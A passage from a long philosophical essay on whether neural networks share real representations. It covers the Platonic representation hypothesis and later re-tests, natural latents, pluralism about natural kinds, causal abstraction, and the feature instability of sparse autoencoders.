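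They suggested three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved that certain networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to make the similarity of two observations equal to the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the two occur together divided by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two events each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time. By chance they would occur together 1% of the time, so the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these frequencies are the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model of this kind must learn the same similarities.

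Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the real world does not meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that in practice the two kinds of model could agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

### What the re-tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, later found two reasons why larger networks might seem more alike than they are. First, some measures of similarity rise with the number of units in a layer, even when the activations are random and unrelated. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a good match by luck.

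To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, using both neighbour-based measures and global measures, which compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on a common overall geometry.

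*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour score looks only at small neighbourhoods, but it also ignores exact distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole data set and also ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and then counts the links that two models share. More capable models also agreed more on this measure, but the trend was weaker when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

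However, their stricter tests heavily penalize small differences in length. If two models agree on a link but one makes it 10% longer, the link keeps 91% of its weight under the most tolerant setting and less than 0.01% under the next, so it is not surprising that independently trained networks fail the stricter tests. A realist about kinds does not need them to pass, since two zoologists can agree that a dolphin is more like a cow than like a tuna without agreeing on how much more.

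*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge by increasing the number of items. With 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because nothing closer is available. With millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained about as similar as before.

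The score between pictures and captions also stayed stable when the neighbourhoods grew with the collection to always include the nearest 1% of items, or 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision models and language models match on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also found that, among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer matched vision models much better on the original test.

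Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this last result largely to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a test of factual knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for these captions, but 0.66 for detailed human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so the correlation seems to depend on how informative a caption is rather than how long it is. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, which is consistent with the models sharing knowledge of what things are like rather than general ability.

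| Comparison | Test items | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, highest score (Huh and colleagues) | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.16 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.135 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million from the web | 0.008 |
| Vision and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.143 |
| Vision and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 with detailed captions | above 0.3 |
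| Two vision models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.538 |

All these scores use ten neighbours. With detailed captions, separate vision and language models agreed more than the two halves of some systems trained to match pictures with text. Chance does not explain this agreement, but the evidence only supports agreement about which broad sorts of thing are alike, not the single shared model of reality that Huh and colleagues proposed. *From Plato to Aristotle (2026)* sensibly concludes that there is no single answer to whether two models share a representation. It arranges the tests from strict to lenient and describes what two models share by listing the tests they pass.

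### Shared data or a shared world?

Networks might learn the same concepts because they have learned about the same world, or because people prepared their training data. A photographer points the camera at a dog rather than the lawn beside it, and the caption writer mentions the dog. A vision model and a language model could then both treat dogs as a group because people find dogs interesting. The networks also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues admit that developers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, either of which could make networks alike.

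Realists can reply that people choose what to photograph but do not choose everything the photographs show, such as the fact that animals with feathers have beaks. Huh and colleagues give colour as an example. They estimated how similar colours are from how often the colours occur together in images, and separately from how words occur together in text. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. But colour is a poor example for a realist, because engineers design cameras to suit human eyes, and people wrote the text.

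Another reply is that networks can learn from much more than holiday photographs, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. Critics answer that people also built the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them, so the data still reflect human interests. But people also designed thermometers and decided to put them in boiling alcohol, and they did not decide what temperature the thermometers would show. Human selection can explain why networks learn about dogs and alcohol rather than other things, but it does not by itself explain why different networks represent dogs and alcohol in similar ways.

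The re-tests suggest that both the data and the world matter. Two vision models agree with each other much more than either agrees with a language model, so the type of data makes a difference. But vision and language models still agree to some extent, so they must have something else in common. The scores don't show how much of this agreement comes from the things that the pictures and captions depict and how much from the people who made them.

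Some philosophers' objections would apply even if the similarity scores were perfect. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that networks trained on different types of data come to resemble one another, but denies that they are converging on reality, because reality is not a representation. This objection is mostly about wording, since networks could converge on one representation that describes reality accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* raises a deeper objection that similarity scores do not determine what a representation is about. If two networks both place foxes near cats, whether they represent *cat* or *cat-shaped thing* is as open a question as it was for one network. To answer it, researchers would have to study how the networks use these representations in their tasks.

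### Different descriptions at different scales

Physicists describe water as a flowing liquid when they design pipes and as separate molecules when they study how it dissolves salt. Critics of the convergence claims argue that all of physics is a patchwork of theories like these, each of which works at its own scale. Even explaining heat by the motion of molecules, the textbook example of connecting two levels, requires someone to decide which differences between molecular states to ignore. If the critics are right, a mind that worked at a very different scale from ours might have entirely different concepts that were no less correct than ours.

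Natural latents already depend on scale in this way. In a simple gas, an estimate of the temperature from N molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)). For a chunk of a trillion molecules, the error is less than one part in a million, so any such chunk is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, but for a chunk of ten it is about 26%. Temperature is therefore a natural latent only for large chunks, just as a coin's bias is nearly natural for 1,000 flips but not for one.

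The objection therefore refutes the idea that every possible mind would have the same concepts. The theorem never supported that idea, because it applies only to agents who predict the same parts of the world. But the objection doesn't show that temperature is a convention. Wentworth argues that in a gas at equilibrium, chaotic collisions soon destroy all usable information except a few quantities, such as the energy, the volume and the number of particles. An observer who wants to predict large chunks of gas has to use those quantities or others that contain the same information. Her size and interests may explain why she studies large chunks, but not why energy is the quantity to measure.

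### Which everyday concepts are natural latents?

Temperature suits the theory best, as gold suited older forms of realism. Wentworth and Lorell are clear that natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts share some fact that we can learn with certainty from any one of them, and are independent of one another once we know that fact. The theorem does not show that *tree*, *chair* or *justice* comes close to meeting these conditions, so that would need a separate argument.

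As indirect evidence, they point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog could take the word to mean *dog or teapot*, *brown thing* or *dog before bedtime*. Since she usually gets it right, she must have narrowed the possibilities before she heard the word. This is good evidence that children share some standard of what is worth naming. But Quine's innate sense of similarity would explain that standard equally well, and people could share that sense because they belong to one species.

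*Tree* is a more promising candidate than *justice* for a concept that different minds would share. A botanist can learn much the same things about oaks from either of two forests, and once she knows what oaks are like, studying the trees in one forest would teach her little more about those in the other. The human concept of justice probably depends on social instincts that evolved in our ancestors, so a mind that had never encountered people might have no use for it.

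Natural latents may help us predict which concepts different minds will share, without separating natural kinds from useful conventions. The concept *weed* is an example. The root and the leaf of a dandelion each reveal that it is a dandelion, but neither reveals that it is a weed, because that depends on gardeners. Now suppose the parts are instead the plants that gardeners pull up and the plants listed on weedkiller labels. From either set, someone could work out roughly which plants count as weeds, and this knowledge would explain much of the connection between the two sets. So *weed* may be close to a natural latent for anyone who has to predict what gardeners do. A network that learned from gardening books would then share the concept with us, as the hypothesis predicts, even though people invented the category.

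### An experiment to separate shared data from shared world

To find out why networks agree, researchers need to vary the world separately from the way people sample it. They could do this in a simulation, but not with real photographs and captions.

Suppose researchers simulate two worlds of animals. In one, animals inherit feathers together with beaks and fur together with teeth. In the other, they inherit feathers with teeth and fur with beaks. Each world has two simulated collectors that decide which animals to record. One mostly records large animals and groups them by habitat, while the other mostly records brightly coloured ones and groups them by size. The researchers then train several networks on each of the four resulting datasets.

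They then show all the networks the same test animals, with every combination of traits equally common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* points out that how far two models agree depends on both the models and the items used to compare them. If most of the test animals had both feathers and beaks, the networks might seem to agree only because those traits occurred together in the test set. The researchers would also test untrained networks, to find out how much of the agreement comes from the networks' design alone.

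If the agreement comes from a shared world, networks that learned about the same world from different collectors should choose similar neighbours, and networks that learned about different worlds from the same collector should not. If it comes from shared data, the results should be reversed. A mixed result would show how much each contributes. The programmers would know the mechanisms in each world, so they could also calculate its natural latents and check whether these are what the networks have in common.

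A simulated collector is much simpler than a civilisation that takes photographs and writes encyclopaedias, so researchers would also want a test with real data. They could leave cameras and microphones running at randomly chosen places and train separate networks on the pictures and the sounds. Nobody would have decided what was worth recording, although people would still have designed the instruments. Robots that choose their own observations would reduce human influence on the data further. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)*, researchers have done little to test whether networks that predict the results of actions converge as vision and language models seem to.

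## Pluralism: many real divisions, chosen by purpose

Dolphins share some traits with land mammals and others with fish, and both sets of traits have real causes. Pluralists conclude that both groupings are real and that which one to use depends on our purpose. They agree with realists that the divisions exist before anyone looks for them, and with conventionalists that people choose among them.

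### The carpenter's cedar

The philosopher John Dupré calls his version of pluralism promiscuous realism. He holds that things can be divided into many, often overlapping kinds, all of them real. In *Disorder* (Dupré 2025), he traces the view to his early disagreement with Putnam, who had assumed that the word "lemon" refers to a biological kind whose members share a genetic structure. The Meyer lemon, for example, is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of mandarin and pomelo. A botanist who studies ancestry has reason to separate it from other lemons, but a cook who needs lemon juice has reason to group them together.

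Carpenters use the word "cedar" in a similar way, for wood that resists rot and often repels moths. In Europe this wood generally comes from trees of the genus *Cedrus*. In the United States it may come from the eastern red cedar, which is a juniper, or the western red cedar, which is a cypress. Carpenters who call all of these cedar aren't mistaken about ancestry, because they are grouping wood by how it behaves, and rot resistance is as real a property as descent.

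Some philosophers object that natural kinds were always meant to be scientific kinds, so how carpenters classify things is irrelevant. Dupré answers that scientists have the same problem. By current estimates, biologists use over two dozen concepts of species, some based on evolutionary history and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. In *Promiscuous Realism*, Wilson argues that an integrative conception of species is a real alternative to this pluralism. In a reply with the same title, Dupré (1996) grants that evolution, ecology and bodily form are connected, but sees no good reason to expect them to produce identical groups. He adds that there might have been more reason if genetic isolation were more common, or if organisms had simple structures like those of the chemical elements. So his pluralism about species depends on how evolution happened to turn out, and biologists could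 have found that one classification served every purpose.

Dupré says his kinds are real because they reflect properties that things actually have. This can't be enough, because by that standard the things that are both round and green would form a real kind. He also says that knowing a thing's kind often helps us predict how it will behave, which is a more demanding condition.

### Kinds as nodes in causal networks

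*Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2015) explains why some groupings support predictions and others do not. Khalidi treats projectibility as a relation between two predicates. If a stone is an emerald, we can infer that it is green, but not that it is oval. A category is more useful when it supports more generalisations and when those generalisations hold more widely. If a sample is gold, we can infer that it melts at 1337 K and has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre at standard temperature and pressure. A sample of dirt may be sand, oil or soot, so perhaps all we can infer is that it is unwanted where it is, which is arguably just what "dirt" means.

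Khalidi requires a natural kind's properties to be linked by causation, not just correlation. We can infer gold's melting point from its colour, lustre and malleability, and vice versa, but none of these properties causes the others. He therefore distinguishes a kind's core properties from the derivative properties they cause. Gold's core properties are atomic number 79 and one of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough to last. These give the atom its radius and, when vast numbers of atoms come together, help to give the metal its colour and density. On his account, a natural kind is a node in a causal network, from which many effects branch out. Unlike Boyd's account of kinds as property clusters, this one requires no mechanism to hold the core properties together, so it can cover electrons as well as ducks.

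A thing can be part of several causal processes, so it can belong to cross-cutting kinds, which overlap without either containing the other. Khalidi has defended such kinds since *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (1998). For example, radiocarbon dating relies on carbon-14, whose atoms have six protons and eight neutrons. Plants absorb it along with the more common carbon-12 because the two react in almost the same way. But a carbon-14 atom has nearly the same mass as a nitrogen-14 atom, which has seven protons and seven neutrons, so an instrument that sorts atoms only by mass can't easily separate them. Sorting by protons groups carbon-14 with carbon-12, while sorting by mass groups it with nitrogen-14, and each grouping predicts what the atom will do in a different process. This is a good answer to Locke's argument from watches, because what we want to study determines which grouping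 we choose, but not what that grouping predicts.

### Dennett's noisy bars

Neither Dupré nor Khalidi says exactly how much we must be able to learn from a grouping before it counts as real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on description length. He considers several pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each picture starts as five black squares separated by white gaps, and random noise then changes some of the dots.

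For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black squares and noise has changed only a few dots, it is shorter to say "five black squares" and list the exceptions.

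We can estimate the saving with the uncertainty formula we applied earlier to redrawn boundaries. If noise changes a proportion p of the dots, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits. Describing the squares adds perhaps a few dozen more.

| Dots changed by noise | Approximate length of the list of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 bits |
| 10% | 422 bits |
| 25% | 730 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits |

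Mentioning the squares still saves bits when noise changes a quarter of the dots, but not when it changes half of them. The picture with half its dots changed began with the same squares as the others, but it no longer contains the pattern.

More than one description can pass the test. Suppose many of the wrong dots in a picture lie in one corner. One person describes the picture as five squares with 10% noise, while another adds a smudge in the corner and has fewer exceptions to list. Both descriptions are shorter than a full list of the dots, and both help people guess dots they have not seen. Dennett thought that people could reasonably prefer different trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy, and that no further fact would make one of the patterns the real one.

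However, the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a short word for the exact arrangement of dots in the noisiest picture, its speakers could describe that picture very briefly, but the dictionary entry for the word would take about 900 bits. The choice of language matters less for a large body of data, because people need the dictionary only once, whereas a real pattern saves bits again and again. The test still does not solve Goodman's puzzle, because describing the emeralds examined so far as grue takes about as many bits as describing them as green.

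### A useful grouping that pluralists reject

A conventionalist may ask what "real" adds once we have chosen a grouping for a purpose. Brigandt thinks philosophers should stop using the term "natural kinds" because it obscures the role of human interests (*How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*). Realists worry instead that pluralism excludes no grouping. Magnus discusses promiscuous realism in "The menace of triviality", a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*.

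Suppose a botanical garden numbers its plants in order of arrival, and two gardeners share the watering by taking the even and the odd numbers. This grouping serves their purpose, but they can't infer anything about a plant's leaves, fruit or ancestry from its having an even number. Even-numbered plants are therefore not a kind by Khalidi's standard or by Dennett's.

So a purpose can't make a division real. The gardeners can choose a grouping, but choosing it doesn't make its members alike. If the gardener who tends the even-numbered plants overwaters them, their roots may all rot, and a plant's number would then help predict whether its roots are rotten. But as in Boyd's reply to Hacking, the grouping would have changed the plants only through ordinary causes.

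Conventionalists can reply that this makes reality a matter of degree, and that people must decide how much a category has to predict. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, suggests a stricter standard, on which natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and agents with a wide range of other aims and capacities. Gold would probably qualify, since jewellers, electricians and chemists all use the category for different reasons. The carpenter's cedar is less certain. If the three trees resist rot for unrelated reasons, someone with no interest in timber would gain little from grouping them. However, Franklin-Hall admits that the range of agents is ultimately relative to us, so her standard reduces the role of human interests without removing it.

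Pluralists also disagree about which categories are natural kinds. Khalidi includes gold and tigers but not juice and pets. Dupré accepts the kinds of ordinary language, and even "pet" supports some inferences, since a vet who knows that an animal is a pet can guess that it eats food from a shop. Realists are right that pluralism has no sharp limit, but it can still exclude clear cases such as the even-numbered plants.

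### Does a network have one true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks. They criticise what they call the assumption of the "One True Decomposition", that there is exactly one correct way to divide a network's activity into parts to explain it. They point out that this assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When sparse autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations more or less finely, researchers tend to treat this as a failure to find the true features, but it may not be a failure if there is no single correct division.

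Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from biology. Scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a larger mechanism, while another researcher may explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that neither explanation is more real or more mechanistic than the other, and that the researcher's goals usually decide which level matters.

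This argument is sound, but it supports only a mild pluralism. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so one explanation fits inside the other. A realist could say that a network has one true hierarchy of parts and that researchers choose only how far down to look. A stronger pluralism needs divisions that cross-cut, as carbon-14's two kinds do. In medicine, for example, a surgeon may divide the body into regions such as the arm and the chest, while a physiologist divides it into systems such as the nerves and the blood vessels, which run through every region. The analogy with levels doesn't show whether networks allow such rival divisions.

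Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors a unique structure. This standard is more demanding than asking whether people can understand the parts. It still needs an account of when a description of a network is true, and they mention causal abstraction as a framework with a similar approach.

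### Causal abstraction in a network that adds

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple, high-level description is true of a complicated system. Its main idea is that the description must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the system, as well as what happens when it runs normally. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the condition as

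τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm that supposedly describes it, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

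Consider a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has two hidden neurons with activations

h₁ = (a + b) + 3c and h₂ = (a + b) − c.

The output is half the sum of these activations, which equals a + b + c. Someone proposes that the network first adds a and b to get a partial sum S, and then adds c. Neither neuron contains S alone, but we can calculate S as (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 and c as (h₁ − h₂)/4.

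To test the proposal, we run the network on two inputs. For 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 12 and 0 and the output is 6. For 4, 1 and 2, they are 11 and 3 and the output is 7. We then replace the first input's partial sum with the second's and keep c the same, which researchers call an interchange intervention. The algorithm predicts an output of 5 + 3 = 8. In the network, a partial sum of 5 and a c of 3 correspond to activations of 14 and 2, and when we set the neurons to those values, the output is 8. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the second input would have given 5.5, and copying only the second neuron's would have given 7.5. The algorithm therefore describes the network, but only if we divide the activation space along new directions.

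The same test rules out an algorithm that adds b and c first. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce identical hidden activations, so any change to the hidden layer must affect both in the same way. But if we replace b + c with 3, its value in the second run, the algorithm predicts 4 for one input and 5 for the other. The network can't match both predictions, however we read its activations. The algorithm is therefore false of this network, even though it gives the correct total for every input and is as easy to understand as the other.

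Analysing real networks often requires a change of directions too. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate results, but they did find the results after rotating the activation space.

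### When every algorithm fits

The test becomes trivial unless we limit how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

The theorem's most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any of the possible outputs. The theorem doesn't apply to the small adding network because its hidden layer doesn't distinguish 1, 2, 3 from 2, 1, 3. When a layer preserves all the information, a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation that we attribute to the network. It can recover the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do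 after the intervention, and select activations that make the network do the same.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one experiment, they used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose a name. They trained maps of different complexity and measured how often, after an interchange intervention, the model gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

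With complex nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activation space, the fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only after full training. Even with nonlinear maps, some fits failed. On the task of comparing pairs, one algorithm that simply copied the first object to an intermediate step never scored much above 50%, apparently because the map lacked the capacity to extract the relevant information.

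Pluralists can't dismiss this result. If every decomposition that allows successful intervention is real, then an untrained language model really identifies the recipient of a mango, and pluralism about networks rules out almost nothing. Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps is therefore too weak a standard for pluralists.

### What a pluralist should require

A pluralist can reject a map that predicts badly without claiming that only one decomposition is correct. For example, Sutter and colleagues tested a map that let them control the model's answers for the names used to train the map, but it did badly on new names.

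Geiger and colleagues defend a similar position. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between them is very complicated, but they think some such claims explain little. In their example, a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. We can expect this only if her mind treats the arrows the same way as the faces, and we could not learn that from a map designed only for shapes and faces. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

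Another option is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable because a layer usually begins by multiplying the previous layer's activations by weights and adding up the results, so a linear map finds information in a form that the next layer can easily use. But the rule may exclude too much. Researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In these representations, a vector's direction stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

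Dennett's test suggests a way to do this by including the map in the length of the description. A short algorithm saves nothing if it needs an enormous map to connect it to the network. This would give a sensible result for the Pythia models. A near-perfect fit required a map with several layers before training but only one or two layers late in training, so the algorithm would count as a better description of the trained model than of the random one. Researchers would still have to agree on how to measure a map in bits, and different methods could rank close candidates differently.

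Some ties would remain even then. Suppose another adding network copies a, b and c each into its own hidden neuron and then adds all three at once. We can calculate a + b from these neurons and change it while leaving c alone, or calculate b + c and change that while leaving a alone. Both orders of addition pass the interchange test for every input, and the maps are linear and equally simple. A pluralist can accept both as accurate guides to what interventions will do. A realist will object that the network never calculates either partial sum, and that only a description in which it adds the three numbers in one step is faithful to it.

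## Does a network have one correct set of features?

Realists and pluralists can agree about the result of every intervention on a small network that adds three numbers and still disagree about how many ways of dividing the network are correct. They can test more with language models. If a model has one correct set of features, different attempts to find it should produce nearly the same list. Researchers have made many such attempts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), varying the number of latents, the random starting point and the training data.

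### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described and criticised the most ambitious form of realism about features, the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network does consists of manipulating directions in its activation space, and that each direction stands for one simple thing that people can understand on its own. A complete list of these directions would then be a complete description of the model. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend this view if someone spelled it out, but he thought some of their plans depended on it, such as the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

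Smith accepted the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. But finding many such directions does not show that networks represent everything this way, and he gave several reasons to doubt that they do.

It is unclear what makes a concept simple. Even if *dog* is simple, it is unclear whether *greyhound* is too, and whether a model should have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A longer list of features is also not always better. An SAE with as many latents as training examples could give each example its own latent, which would reconstruct the examples perfectly but explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, and so ends up with no number system.

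Smith also argues that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move led to better positions on average. The choice depends on the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored in any one place in the program. Smith follows Dennett in calling this tacit representation, and adds that some knowledge has to be tacit. If a program could move a knight only by consulting a representation of the rule, it would need some way to apply the rule, and if that required another representation, the process would never end.

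This last argument defeats the idea that every ability rests on an explicit representation, but not the more modest realist view that a network computes with a definite set of directions, whether or not people can understand them. Smith made a similar distinction in a later review of his own essay. He wrote that he should have been more confident, and that the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every direction has a simple meaning. He found the modest version more defensible but was still sceptical of it. He also thought the field had largely stopped treating SAEs as a way to find a model's true variables and now used them as tools for exploration.

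Smith noted that, under stronger versions of the hypothesis, a large and well-tuned SAE should settle on a definite set of directions. At the time, he knew of no evidence that this happened, even in toy models.

### Would it be a miracle if features were not real?

Realists also have a general argument from the philosophy of science. Putnam argued that our best scientific theories must be approximately true, and that the things they describe, such as electrons, must exist, because otherwise the theories' success in making new predictions would be a miracle.

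Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of them. They argue that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. Now suppose an explanation of the network correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the features in it pass three tests: the activations carry information about the feature, the model does worse without that information, and inserting the information into other activations makes the model respond as if its input had the feature. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if such an explanation had nothing to do with how the network works. They conclude that we should be realists about features, which they understand as the variables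 in a network's computation.

This is a good argument against the view that features exist only in the mind of the interpreter. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim, with little support, that a network has just one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structures. An explanation can succeed without being the only one that does. For example, two different orders of addition passed every interchange test on the network that copied a, b and c into separate neurons, and neither passed by chance.

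Philosophers have raised a related objection to Putnam's original argument. Nineteenth-century physicists predicted the behaviour of light very accurately while believing it was a wave in an ether, which does not exist. Similarly, an SAE might reconstruct activations accurately even if some of its latents correspond to nothing the network uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves suspect that the tests researchers run in practice are much too weak to support their conclusion. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Anyone who uses an SAE, for example, already assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. A realist can say that different explanations are partial views of one structure, but the no-miracles argument does not show this, so it matters what researchers find when they change the method.

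### How features split and disappear

Researchers noticed early on that the latents an SAE learns depend on how many it has room for. One SAE had a single latent for base64, a code that writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Pluralists need not see it as a failure, since a broad kind and a narrower kind within it, such as *bird* and *duck*, can both be real.

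A second effect, *feature absorption*, is harder for anyone to accept. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but the sparsity penalty discourages this. If the two directions are perpendicular and each latent has strength 1, the penalty is 2. A single latent that points halfway between them could produce the same output with a penalty of 1.41. The SAE may therefore add *begins with L* to the latent for "lion" and leave the general latent inactive for that word.

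The general latent then responds to words that begin with L, except for "lion". This category is almost as odd as *grue*, and we have no reason to think the network itself makes the exception. The exception results from how the SAE reduces its penalty.

### Changing the number of latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs get closer to one correct set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google.

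The first method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and tests whether this improves the smaller one's reconstruction of activations. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the new latent must overlap with the old ones, so that some information is counted twice.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, roughly predicted whether a new latent would help or do harm. For GPT-2, a new latent usually helped if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and usually did harm if its similarity to any of them was higher. Two random directions in this model's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, ignoring the sign, so 0.7 is far above chance.

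Leask and colleagues increased SAE size in four steps, from 768 latents to 12,288, and found both latents with new information and latents that overlapped with earlier ones. The latents with new information show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. A realist can accept this, because what is on an incomplete list can still be correct. The overlapping latents are more of a problem for realists. Some were finer versions of one earlier latent, but others resembled several earlier latents, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

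The earlier example of red and blue shapes shows how this might happen. Leask and colleagues use Smith's version, which has three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a *blue square* latent even if the model represents blue and square separately.

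Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's latents. It broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. The parts it found often resembled latents in smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and they recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

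These results show that the latents of a large SAE are often not basic units, but not that their parts are more basic for the model. *Scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person* describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so unless the other parts distinguish the two, the breakdown leaves out what makes the latent specific to Einstein. The model may have a separate direction for Einstein that the meta-SAE describes only through concepts associated with him.

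### Changing the random seed

Researchers can at least give a reason for choosing a particular number of latents, but not for choosing a particular random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

They paired the latents in the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. Each latent has one direction for reading its strength from the activations and another for rebuilding them, so they did the pairing once for each direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

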